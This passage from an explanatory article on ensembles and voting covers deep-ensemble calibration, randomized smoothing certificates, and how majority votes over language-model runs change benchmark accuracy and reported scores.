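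With two classes, the lower limit is DER − 1. A vote can be wrong only if at least half of the networks are wrong. If competence holds, such inputs are at most twice as common as inputs that two random networks both get wrong. If the average error is L and the disagreement rate is D, two networks are both wrong on L − D/2 of the inputs, so the vote's error is at most 2L − D. Voting therefore reduces the error by at least D − L, and dividing this by L gives DER − 1.

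We can reuse the two invented sets of 100 yes/no questions from the earlier illustration of Liu's two-run test, now supposing that each pair of answers comes from two networks drawn from a large, competent ensemble.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Networks disagree | 26 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 18 |
| Average error | 21% | 21% |
| Disagreement-error ratio | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Share of errors removed | 24% to 100% | 0% to 29% |
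| Accuracy of the vote | 84% to 100% | 79% to 85% |

With two classes, a ratio above 1 is exactly Liu's condition for a guaranteed gain from three votes. Competence extends the guarantee to large votes. On set A, it raises the lowest possible score of an unlimited vote from the 70% shown in the previous section to 84%.

The guarantee is weaker with more classes, because two networks can disagree and both be wrong. For ten classes, the lower limit is 1.8 × DER − 2.6, which is positive only if DER is above 1.44.

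Theisen and colleagues checked these results with ensembles of 5 to 100 members on tasks including images, film reviews and medical records. Competence held almost everywhere, with slight violations on two small text tasks. In six of eight settings, the correlation between the disagreement-error ratio and the improvement rate was at least 0.96. The slope varied with the type of model, so the ratio doesn't predict the gain exactly.

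They also found that networks gain less from voting once they fit their training data perfectly, as large networks often do. They trained groups of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, while varying the networks' size and training settings. Every group with a ratio below 1 contained only networks that made no errors on the training data, and these groups improved much less. They also adapted BERT, a language network, to seven text classification tasks. Ensembles of 25 of these models had ratios below 1 on every task and gained little.

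A random forest is a vote of many decision trees, each of which classifies an input through a series of simple tests. As the trees grew, the gain from voting rose until they fitted their training data, then stayed level. A tree stops growing when it has no training errors left to fix. But engineers can keep enlarging a network past that point, and in one set of experiments with simple networks, the gain from voting then fell steadily.

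Ensembles are even less attractive now that developers usually start from a large pretrained model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own data. Copies fine-tuned from the same model tend to be too similar for averaging to help much, according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), and training or running several large models can cost too much. Developers therefore mostly use deep ensembles for medium-sized models that they train from scratch.

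Sharing weights between the networks saves memory, but it can also make their answers too similar. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested BatchEnsemble, which stores one set of weights and a small set of learned multipliers for each member. On handwritten digits, its four members gave almost identical answers, even when the images were distorted. On CIFAR-10, the method was no more accurate than a single network. An earlier study had reported better results, but with larger networks and much longer training.

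### Unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers often face inputs that differ systematically from their training data, such as photos taken with a different camera or in fog. Researchers call this dataset shift. It lowers accuracy and can make a network's probabilities misleading. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it gives its prediction a 90% probability. Calibration error is the average gap between the network's probabilities and how often it is right. If a network gives its predictions a 90% probability on 100 images and is right on 70, the gap for those images is 20 percentage points.

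Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the standard comparison of methods under shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, including blur and fog, at five strengths each. They compared a single network, an ensemble of ten, 128 passes of dropout, and temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by one number, chosen to make its probabilities well calibrated on ordinary images. The table gives the median and upper quartile of calibration error across the distorted test sets, in points.

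| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The ensemble's advantage was greatest when the distortion was severe. It also had the highest accuracy on distorted images, although every method became less accurate as distortion increased. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 networks, but most of the gain came from the first five. But on rotated digits, a method that learns a range of values for each weight coped best with heavy shift, and on heavily altered advertising data, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble.

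Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the accuracy gain can be small. They used the highest distortion strength for their corrupted images.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 3.4 | 32.3 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.1 | 25.1 |
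| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| Shared weights | 93.8% | 54.7% | 3.2 | 30.8 |

The deep ensemble made about 19% fewer errors than a single network on clean images but only about 4% fewer on corrupted ones, a reduction small enough to be partly chance. Its calibration error on corrupted images was more than a third lower than the single network's, but still about 21 points. The ensemble was still badly overconfident on these images, so ensembling doesn't make a classifier safe to use on images unlike its training data.

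Averaging the networks' probabilities never gives a worse Brier score than the average of their individual scores, a guarantee that voting lacks. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and two networks give "cat" 90% and 50%, with the rest on "dog". Their scores are 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction is 70% cat, which scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The improvement, here 0.08, always equals the variance among the networks' predictions, summed over the classes. Accuracy has no such guarantee, because averaging can move the top probability to the wrong class.

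More elaborate ensembles have not clearly done better. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, replaced each ordinary network with a Bayesian one, which uses a distribution over possible weights instead of a single set. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones did better on familiar data. The Bayesian ones traded some performance on familiar data for better results on measures involving unfamiliar inputs.

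### One larger network

Running an ensemble of four networks takes four times as much computation as running one of them, so a single larger network is a natural alternative. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared four averaged ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 94.26% and the larger network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, the ensemble scored 86.10% and the larger network 86.26%.

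The two options also tended to improve predictions on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much each option improved the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer photographs, about as high as they would expect between two ensembles or between two large networks.

Abe and colleagues then tested whether ensembles have any special resistance to shift. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one, in a nearly straight line. A method has effective robustness if it does better on shifted data than this line predicts. They built ensembles from 137 CIFAR-10 networks, 78 ImageNet networks and others they trained themselves. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, as did dropout and ensembles that mixed different designs. Ensembles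 therefore did better on shifted data by about as much as their better accuracy on ordinary data would suggest.

This seems to conflict with a test by Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the width of their single network and found no improvement under medium or heavy distortion. But they enlarged the network by a fixed amount, while Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always straightforward, and they still regard an ensemble as a reliable way to improve a given model. They also limit their conclusion to neural networks, so it doesn't cover random forests.

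*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that calibration tended to get worse as models grew, so size alone is not a substitute for an ensemble if the aim is reliable probabilities. For one network design, the paper also found that a pretrained version was better calibrated than one trained from scratch. For many users today, the practical alternative to an ensemble is therefore a good pretrained model.

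### Voting over noisy copies

Attackers can change an image too slightly for people to notice and still make the network choose a different class. Later attacks have defeated many proposed defences, but randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, has a proven guarantee against small changes. Earlier work introduced the method with weaker guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the strongest guarantee possible without knowing more about the network.

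Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on images with random noise added. Each pixel value changes by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of a new image, run the network on each, and note the most common class, A.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the network assigns to A.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of A under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
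5. If p is above one half, return A with a certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, return no answer.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. The general formula also uses an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The procedure takes the most cautious value, p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler formula in step 5.

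The radius limits the total size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can turn one value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by 8 each on the usual 0 to 255 scale. No change smaller than the radius can alter the class that wins the vote over unlimited noisy copies, but that class may be incorrect.

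It works because a small change to the image shifts its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions of copies largely overlap. The share of copies that the network assigns to A can therefore fall only gradually. In the worst case, a change of length d reduces that share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the network still assigns at least 61% of the copies to A after a change of length 0.5, and A keeps its majority for any change shorter than 0.64.

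Many copies are needed to show that p is close to 1. Even if the network assigns all n copies to A, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). For 100 copies that is 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. For 100,000 copies it is 0.99993, which gives 3.8σ. Using a thousand times as many copies therefore makes the largest possible radius only about 2.5 times as large.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Classifying one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, and the answer was right on 65% of images. The vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of images, a share that fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker could still make the vote too close on more images.

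The noise also reduces accuracy. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the method classifies correctly and certifies to at least the given radius.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii, but it also makes the images harder to classify. As a rough comparison, the single ImageNet network that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used, which had a different design, classified 77.8% of ordinary images correctly.

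*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to models that process both images and text. It describes smoothing as still the leading certification method for large networks, and notes that it typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling by calculating how noise would spread through the network. The calculation treats the network as approximately linear near the image, an approximation that counting votes doesn't need. This made certification almost ten times faster. It also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% for the best earlier method to 86.1%, at a radius of 0.5 measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

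A certificate still covers only small changes to pixel values, and *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. Many harmless changes exceed the certified radius. Adding 8 out of 255 to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels makes it only slightly brighter, but the change has length 12 by Cohen and colleagues' measure, four times the largest radius in the table.

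## How much does voting add for language models?

On hard mathematics contests, a plain majority vote over many runs usually removes between 20% and 70% of the errors a modern language model makes in a single run. On multiple-choice science questions, it removes a much smaller share. On tests where a model already gets nearly everything right, voting can add only a point or two.

### Early results on school mathematics

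When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, they sampled 40 runs per question and repeated the procedure ten times to get a stable average. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, where voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also tested four other models on the same problems.

| Model | One answer | Vote of 40 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
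|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 | 10% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 13% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 | 45% |

The last column uses the same measure as the earlier table on image networks. For PaLM, that measure is 17.9 points out of a possible 43.5.

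Stronger models gained more from voting. A weak model rarely reaches the right answer, so voting rarely selects it. In the extreme case, Wang and colleagues tested UL2 on joining the last letters of four words, and it scored 0% both with a single answer and with a vote over 40 answers.

The gain from voting also depends on the kind of question. PaLM scored 79.0% with one answer per question on both SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Voting raised its score to 86.6% on SVAMP but only to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA.

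The "one answer" column comes from greedy decoding rather than a randomly sampled run, so these gains reflect both the switch to sampling and the voting. In Liu's yes/no tests, models were more accurate at low temperatures. If the same was true here, voting improved on a single sampled run by more than the table shows.

### Reasoning models on contest problems

Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, in which the models often check and correct their work before answering. This could leave fewer mistakes for voting to fix. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from plain voting as a baseline for their own method, which weights runs by confidence. They generated 4,096 runs per question, drew 512 of them for each vote, and averaged the results over 64 draws.

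They used four mathematics contests and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts with PhD-level knowledge. AIME is an American exam for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers below 1,000. Each table cell shows the single-run accuracy, the accuracy of a 512-run vote and, in brackets, the share of errors that voting removed.

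| Test | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.0 → 86.7 (22%) | 80.6 → 85.3 (24%) | 91.9 → 96.7 (59%) |
| AIME 2025 | 76.9 → 82.3 (23%) | 71.7 → 80.1 (30%) | 91.8 → 97.0 (63%) |
| BRUMO 2025 | 80.0 → 93.2 (66%) | 78.0 → 93.3 (70%) | 75.6 → 86.7 (45%) |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.1 → 69.6 (27%) | 51.9 → 63.3 (24%) | 78.9 → 92.9 (66%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.8 → 72.5 (26%) | 68.9 → 72.2 (11%) | – |

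Voting helped in all 14 cases. On AIME 2025, it reduced Qwen3-32B's error rate of 28.3% by 8.4 points and GPT-OSS-120B's error rate of 8.2% by 5.2 points. Voting therefore removed a larger share of GPT-OSS's errors (63%) than of Qwen's (30%), even though Qwen gained more points.

These percentages rest on few problems. Repeating the draw 64 times averages out the luck of which runs are chosen, but not the luck of which problems are on the exam. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. A single run of GPT-OSS-120B misses about 2.5 of the 30 problems on average, and the vote misses about one, so the 63% depends on roughly one and a half problems. The HMMT result is somewhat firmer, because a single run misses about 6 of 30 problems and the vote about 2.

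Komiyama and colleagues estimated the accuracy of an unlimited vote for 11 open models, using at least 80 runs per question and discarding runs without a readable answer. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B had the same single-run accuracy, 74.4%. Unlimited voting raised GPT-OSS-20B to 90.0%, removing 61% of its errors, and Qwen3-14B to 80.0%, removing 22%. GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was right on 27 of the 30 problems, but its individual runs often gave a different answer. Qwen3-14B answered more consistently, but its most common answer was right on only 24 problems.

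### Smaller gains on science questions

Komiyama and colleagues also tested six of the models on GPQA Diamond, where even unlimited votes removed only 4% to 22% of errors. Qwen3-30B, which had the highest single-run accuracy, improved the least, from 72.0% to 73.2%. Voting had removed about 30% of this model's errors on each of the two AIME exams.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, shows the same contrast. It reports single-run scores next to scores from votes over 64 runs for three OpenAI models.

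| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 → 13.4 (5%) | 50.6 → 56.1 (11%) |
| o1-preview | 44.6 → 56.7 (22%) | 73.3 → 78.3 (19%) |
| o1 | 74.4 → 83.3 (35%) | 77.3 → 78.0 (3%) |

On AIME, voting removed a larger share of the errors for each stronger model. On GPQA, voting barely improved o1's score, and on the biology questions it scored slightly lower than a single run, at 68.4% against 69.2%.

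Two things probably explain the difference. Wrong runs can spread over about a thousand possible answers on AIME, but over only three on a four-option question, where one wrong option can easily get most of their votes. Science questions also depend more on facts, and if a model has learned a fact wrongly, every run starts from the same mistake.

### Does voting still matter for strong models?

Some recent tests suggest that voting no longer adds much. Loo (2025), in *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on MATH-500, competition problems that are now easy for strong models. The larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 98% with one run, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 with 20 runs. It gained only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

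Loo concluded that large numbers of runs add little for their cost. The gains were small in points, but Pro could have gained at most 2 points and it gained 1.6, cutting its errors by 80%. Loo tested the smaller model on only 250 questions, so its gain on HotpotQA was a single question. If Pro answered the same number, one run missed five questions and the combined answer missed one. The method also wasn't strictly a vote, because another model read all the runs and chose the answer they best supported. Loo acknowledges that the tests may have been too easy to show real differences.

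Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, did count votes, on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Model | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |

The data are too weak to support Mehta's reading that voting helps some models and harms others, or the suggestion that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several solutions. Of the eight comparisons with a single run, only GPT-5.2's gain at five runs passed the usual significance test (p = 0.031), and it would not pass after a correction for making eight comparisons. Some results must be missing, because a score of 74.3% isn't possible on 100 problems. Voting also can't make a model overthink, because no run has access to the others.

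The single-run scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, scored 91.9% with one run in Liu's test on GSM8K problems. Mehta limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and the program took the last number in any reply without a clearly marked answer. A model that reached the limit partway through a calculation would have given a wrong answer even if its reasoning contained no mistakes. Some of GPT-5.2's gain may come from outvoting these cut-off replies.

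Strong models gain little from voting on easy tests, where few errors are left to fix, but they can still gain on hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B gained 14 points on HMMT. Voting also doesn't reliably remove a smaller share of errors as models get stronger. On AIME the share rose from GPT-4o to o1, and on GPQA it peaked at o1-preview and then fell sharply. The gain depends on how many of a model's remaining errors vary from run to run, which a single-run score doesn't measure.

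### Errors that the newest models repeat

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this for current models. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, then ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

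They did not test voting, but they report answer availability at four runs, the chance that at least one of the four is right. A vote can't return an answer that no run gave, so a vote over four runs can't score higher than this.

| Model | Single-run accuracy | Right at least once in four runs | Most errors a four-run vote could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 41% |
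| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 48% |

Voting over four runs would barely help GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model, here, because it repeats nearly all its errors in every run. For the other 17 models, voting could remove at most 29% to 48% of errors, depending on the model. An actual vote would remove fewer, because the right answer has to win the vote, not just appear in one of the runs.

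Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to misperceiving images, mainly the positions, directions and numbers of objects.

### Being right once and being right every time

Accuracy is an average, and a user who relies on a model for a routine task may care more about whether it ever fails. Kelly and colleagues therefore use two stricter measures. One is the chance that four runs on the same question are all correct. The other uses families of four questions, an original and three close variants with changed names, order or layout. It counts a family as solved only if all 16 runs, four per question, are correct.

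For the top five models, the average falls as follows:

| Requirement | Average of the top five |
|---|---|
| One run right | 96.9% |
| Four runs right on one question | 95.5% |
| All 16 runs right on four related questions | 85.8% |

Repeating the same question lowers these models' scores by only 1.3 points. Most of the drop comes from adding the variants, so the 85.8% doesn't mean that they give a different answer to the same question 14% of the time. Much of the drop is simple multiplication. A model with a 95.5% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row has an 83% chance of doing so on all of four unrelated questions.

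Small differences in accuracy grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single run but 29.4 points behind on the 16-run measure.

Voting can improve consistency more than it improves accuracy. If a model gets a yes/no question right in 90% of runs, a five-run majority vote is right 99.14% of the time, a gain of about 9 points. If someone asks the question on four separate days, single runs give four right answers with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. A fresh five-run vote each day raises that probability to 0.9914⁴ = 0.97, a gain of 31 points.

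Voting works only if the model usually gets the question right. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall on the 16-run measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. The other half came from questions on which its runs disagreed, and voting could correct some of those.

### How voted scores enter published results

A published score may come from one run or from many, and the number of runs can change the score by more than the gap between rival models. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gives three scores on AIME 2024: 74% with one run per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 runs, and 93% with 1,000 runs. For the 93%, OpenAI ranked the runs with a learned scoring function, which is closer to the verifier methods described earlier than to voting. The increase from 83% to 93% therefore doesn't show the effect of adding more votes.

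OpenAI's main chart showed single runs as solid bars and 64-run votes as shaded extensions. But the text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, while the appendix lists 9.3% for one run and 13.4% for the vote.

In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released two reasoning models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, with the label "cons@64", meaning a vote of 64 runs. xAI's chart placed both models above OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees publicly objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's 64-run score (Tech Edition, 2025). Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports the single-run scores.

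| Model | One run | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | left out of the chart |

With one run each, OpenAI's model leads and Grok 3 comes last. The order reverses when xAI's voting results are compared with OpenAI's single run. Voting also changes the order of xAI's two models.

With voting, o3-mini-high's missing score could have been above or below 93.3%. Voting would have had to remove half of the model's errors to reach that score. In tests by Fu and colleagues on the same exam, voting removed 63% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors and 30% of Qwen3-32B's. Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, insisted that the company had done nothing wrong, according to ChainCatcher (2025). xAI's announcement disclosed the 64-run vote for the AIME 2025 score, but it gave scores on other tests, such as 84.6% on GPQA, without stating the number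 of runs.

Labels like "cons@64" don't help if a product combines several runs internally and returns one answer. Later in 2025, xAI sold a version of Grok 4 called Heavy, which uses several agents to answer a question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools, and Heavy scored 44.4%, according to Scientific American. Heavy also has tools, so it should be compared with the 38.6% score, which makes the gain about 6 points, or 9% of the remaining errors, instead of 19.

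Kelly and colleagues (2026) compared models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They reported the average accuracy of single runs, with a margin of error, and each model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Effort can matter as much as the number of runs. On the 16-run measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting.

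## When does a vote settle on the wrong answer?

With enough runs, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. A vote backfires on a question when it is less accurate than a single run. Backfire is common on hard multiple-choice questions, although the loss of accuracy is usually small. It is hard to detect without an answer key, because runs that agree on a wrong answer look much like runs that agree on a right one.

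### Backfire on hard science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often a vote settles on the wrong answer, using all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Two small models not trained to reason at length, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered every question 64 times. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses. Before analysing the other 151, Bahuguna pre-registered (publicly fixed) the prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

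Over all 198 questions, the rates were 56.6% and 65.7%. Voting still slightly raised both models' overall accuracy, because the gains were larger than the losses, though fewer.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one run | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-run vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions where voting lowered accuracy | 112 | 130 |
| Average loss on those questions | 16.5 points | 15 points |
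| Questions the vote got right | 73 | 62 |
| Average gain on those questions | 33 points | 44 points |

We can calculate the average losses and gains from voting using another of Bahuguna's results. A perfect chooser that picked whichever would do better on each question, one run or a 64-run vote, would score 46.2% with Qwen and 41.0% with Llama. Its lead over the vote is the sum of all the losses, and its lead over a single run is the sum of all the gains.

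With 64 stored runs there is only one possible 64-run vote, so the vote on each question is either right or wrong. If it is wrong, the loss equals the share of runs that were right. On Qwen's 112 losing questions, that share averaged about one in six, which is worse than guessing among four options. Voting reduced it to zero, losing the equivalent of about 18.5 correct answers. Gains on other questions were equivalent to about 24 correct answers, so the net gain was just over 5, or 2.7% of the 198 questions.

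The worst single loss was 47 points, which would happen if 30 runs chose the right answer and 34 chose the same wrong one. If those were the model's true odds, a vote over 64 new runs would pick the right answer about 30% of the time. The largest losses are therefore partly due to luck.

A question counts as backfire if the vote is wrong but at least one of the 64 runs was right. On a four-option test, 64 runs nearly always include the right option at least once, so the backfire rate is close to the vote's error rate. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 125 questions, of which 112 count as backfire, and Llama's was wrong on 136, of which 130 count. A model that does badly on a multiple-choice test will almost automatically have a high backfire rate, so the pre-registered threshold of one third was easy to pass.

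Results differ on questions with open answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, ran three open reasoning models 16 times on each of 150 contest mathematics problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one run gave the correct answer in 87.7%. Only 43% of the wrong votes had a correct answer among their runs. In the other 57%, every run was wrong, so voting did no worse than a single run.

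In Bahuguna's results, a 64-run vote scored 31.8% on the 151 held-out questions, the same as a single run. Qwen did worse on these questions than on the other 47. The vote gained correct answers on some questions but lost as many on others, so the extra runs did not make every answer safer.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Adding more runs to a vote can also lower a model's overall score. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* In one test, the model judged whether the evidence on each of 500 factual claims supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient. As the number of runs grew from 2 to 1,000, the vote's accuracy rose and then fell.

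The cause was a mix of easy and hard claims, as in Liu's invented question sets. The model gave the right verdict in 67% of runs on one claim but only 34% on another, where it gave the same wrong verdict in 56%.

For yes/no questions of two kinds, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of runs:

K* = 2 × log[α/(1 − α) × (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here α is the share of questions with a success rate p₁ above one half, and the remaining questions have a rate p₂ below it. The formula gives a peak if accuracy rises at first and p₁ is further from one half than p₂ is. For Liu's set with 70% of questions at 0.9 and 30% at 0.4, it gives 2 × log(9.33)/log(2.67), or about 4.6, which matches the peak at five runs.

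In practice, nobody knows the success rates in advance. Chen and colleagues estimate the whole accuracy curve from a small number of runs on questions with known answers, and their predictions matched GPT-3.5's measured accuracy well. Bahuguna built a similar estimator for GPQA and compared it with a simpler rule. Whether the estimator did better depended on which runs the program happened to draw, so the test did not show an advantage.

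### Wrong answers that coincide

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) show in *Which Answers Agree?* how much it can matter whether wrong runs give the same answer. Suppose a question has 20 stored runs, 8 of them right, and the vote is taken over nine runs drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong runs gave the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they gave 12 different answers.

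The collision index measures where a model falls between these extremes. It is the probability that two wrong runs, picked at random from the same question, gave the same answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong runs, nₐ is the number that gave the wrong answer a, and the sum is over all the wrong answers. In the earlier counting question, six of the ten runs were wrong: three gave 47, two gave 53 and one gave 27. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5) = 8/30, or about 0.27. If all six wrong runs had given 47, the index would have been 1 and 47 would have beaten the correct answer by six votes to four.

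*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses this index to test whether reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B eight times per question in both modes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can either write a long chain of reasoning or answer without one. Both modes use the same weights, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in training and size as well, so comparing them can't settle the question. The runs covered five tests.

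MATH-500, AIME and AMC (an easier contest that leads to AIME) have open answers. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, has up to ten. The table also shows the share of questions at risk, meaning those that fewer than half of the runs get right (three or fewer out of eight). Althoubi calls these the danger zone. Each cell gives the value with reasoning off, then on.

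| Test | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Questions at risk, 8B | Questions at risk, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

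The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. That figure overstates the certainty, because the ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights. Four of the ten differences could also plausibly be zero.

The comparison could also be unfair because a model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and the questions it still gets wrong tend to be harder. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B got 117 questions wrong in at least two runs with reasoning off, but only 25 with it on. Althoubi repeated the test using only questions that had at least two wrong runs in both modes. One comparison had too few such questions to use. In the other nine, the index rose by nearly as much as before.

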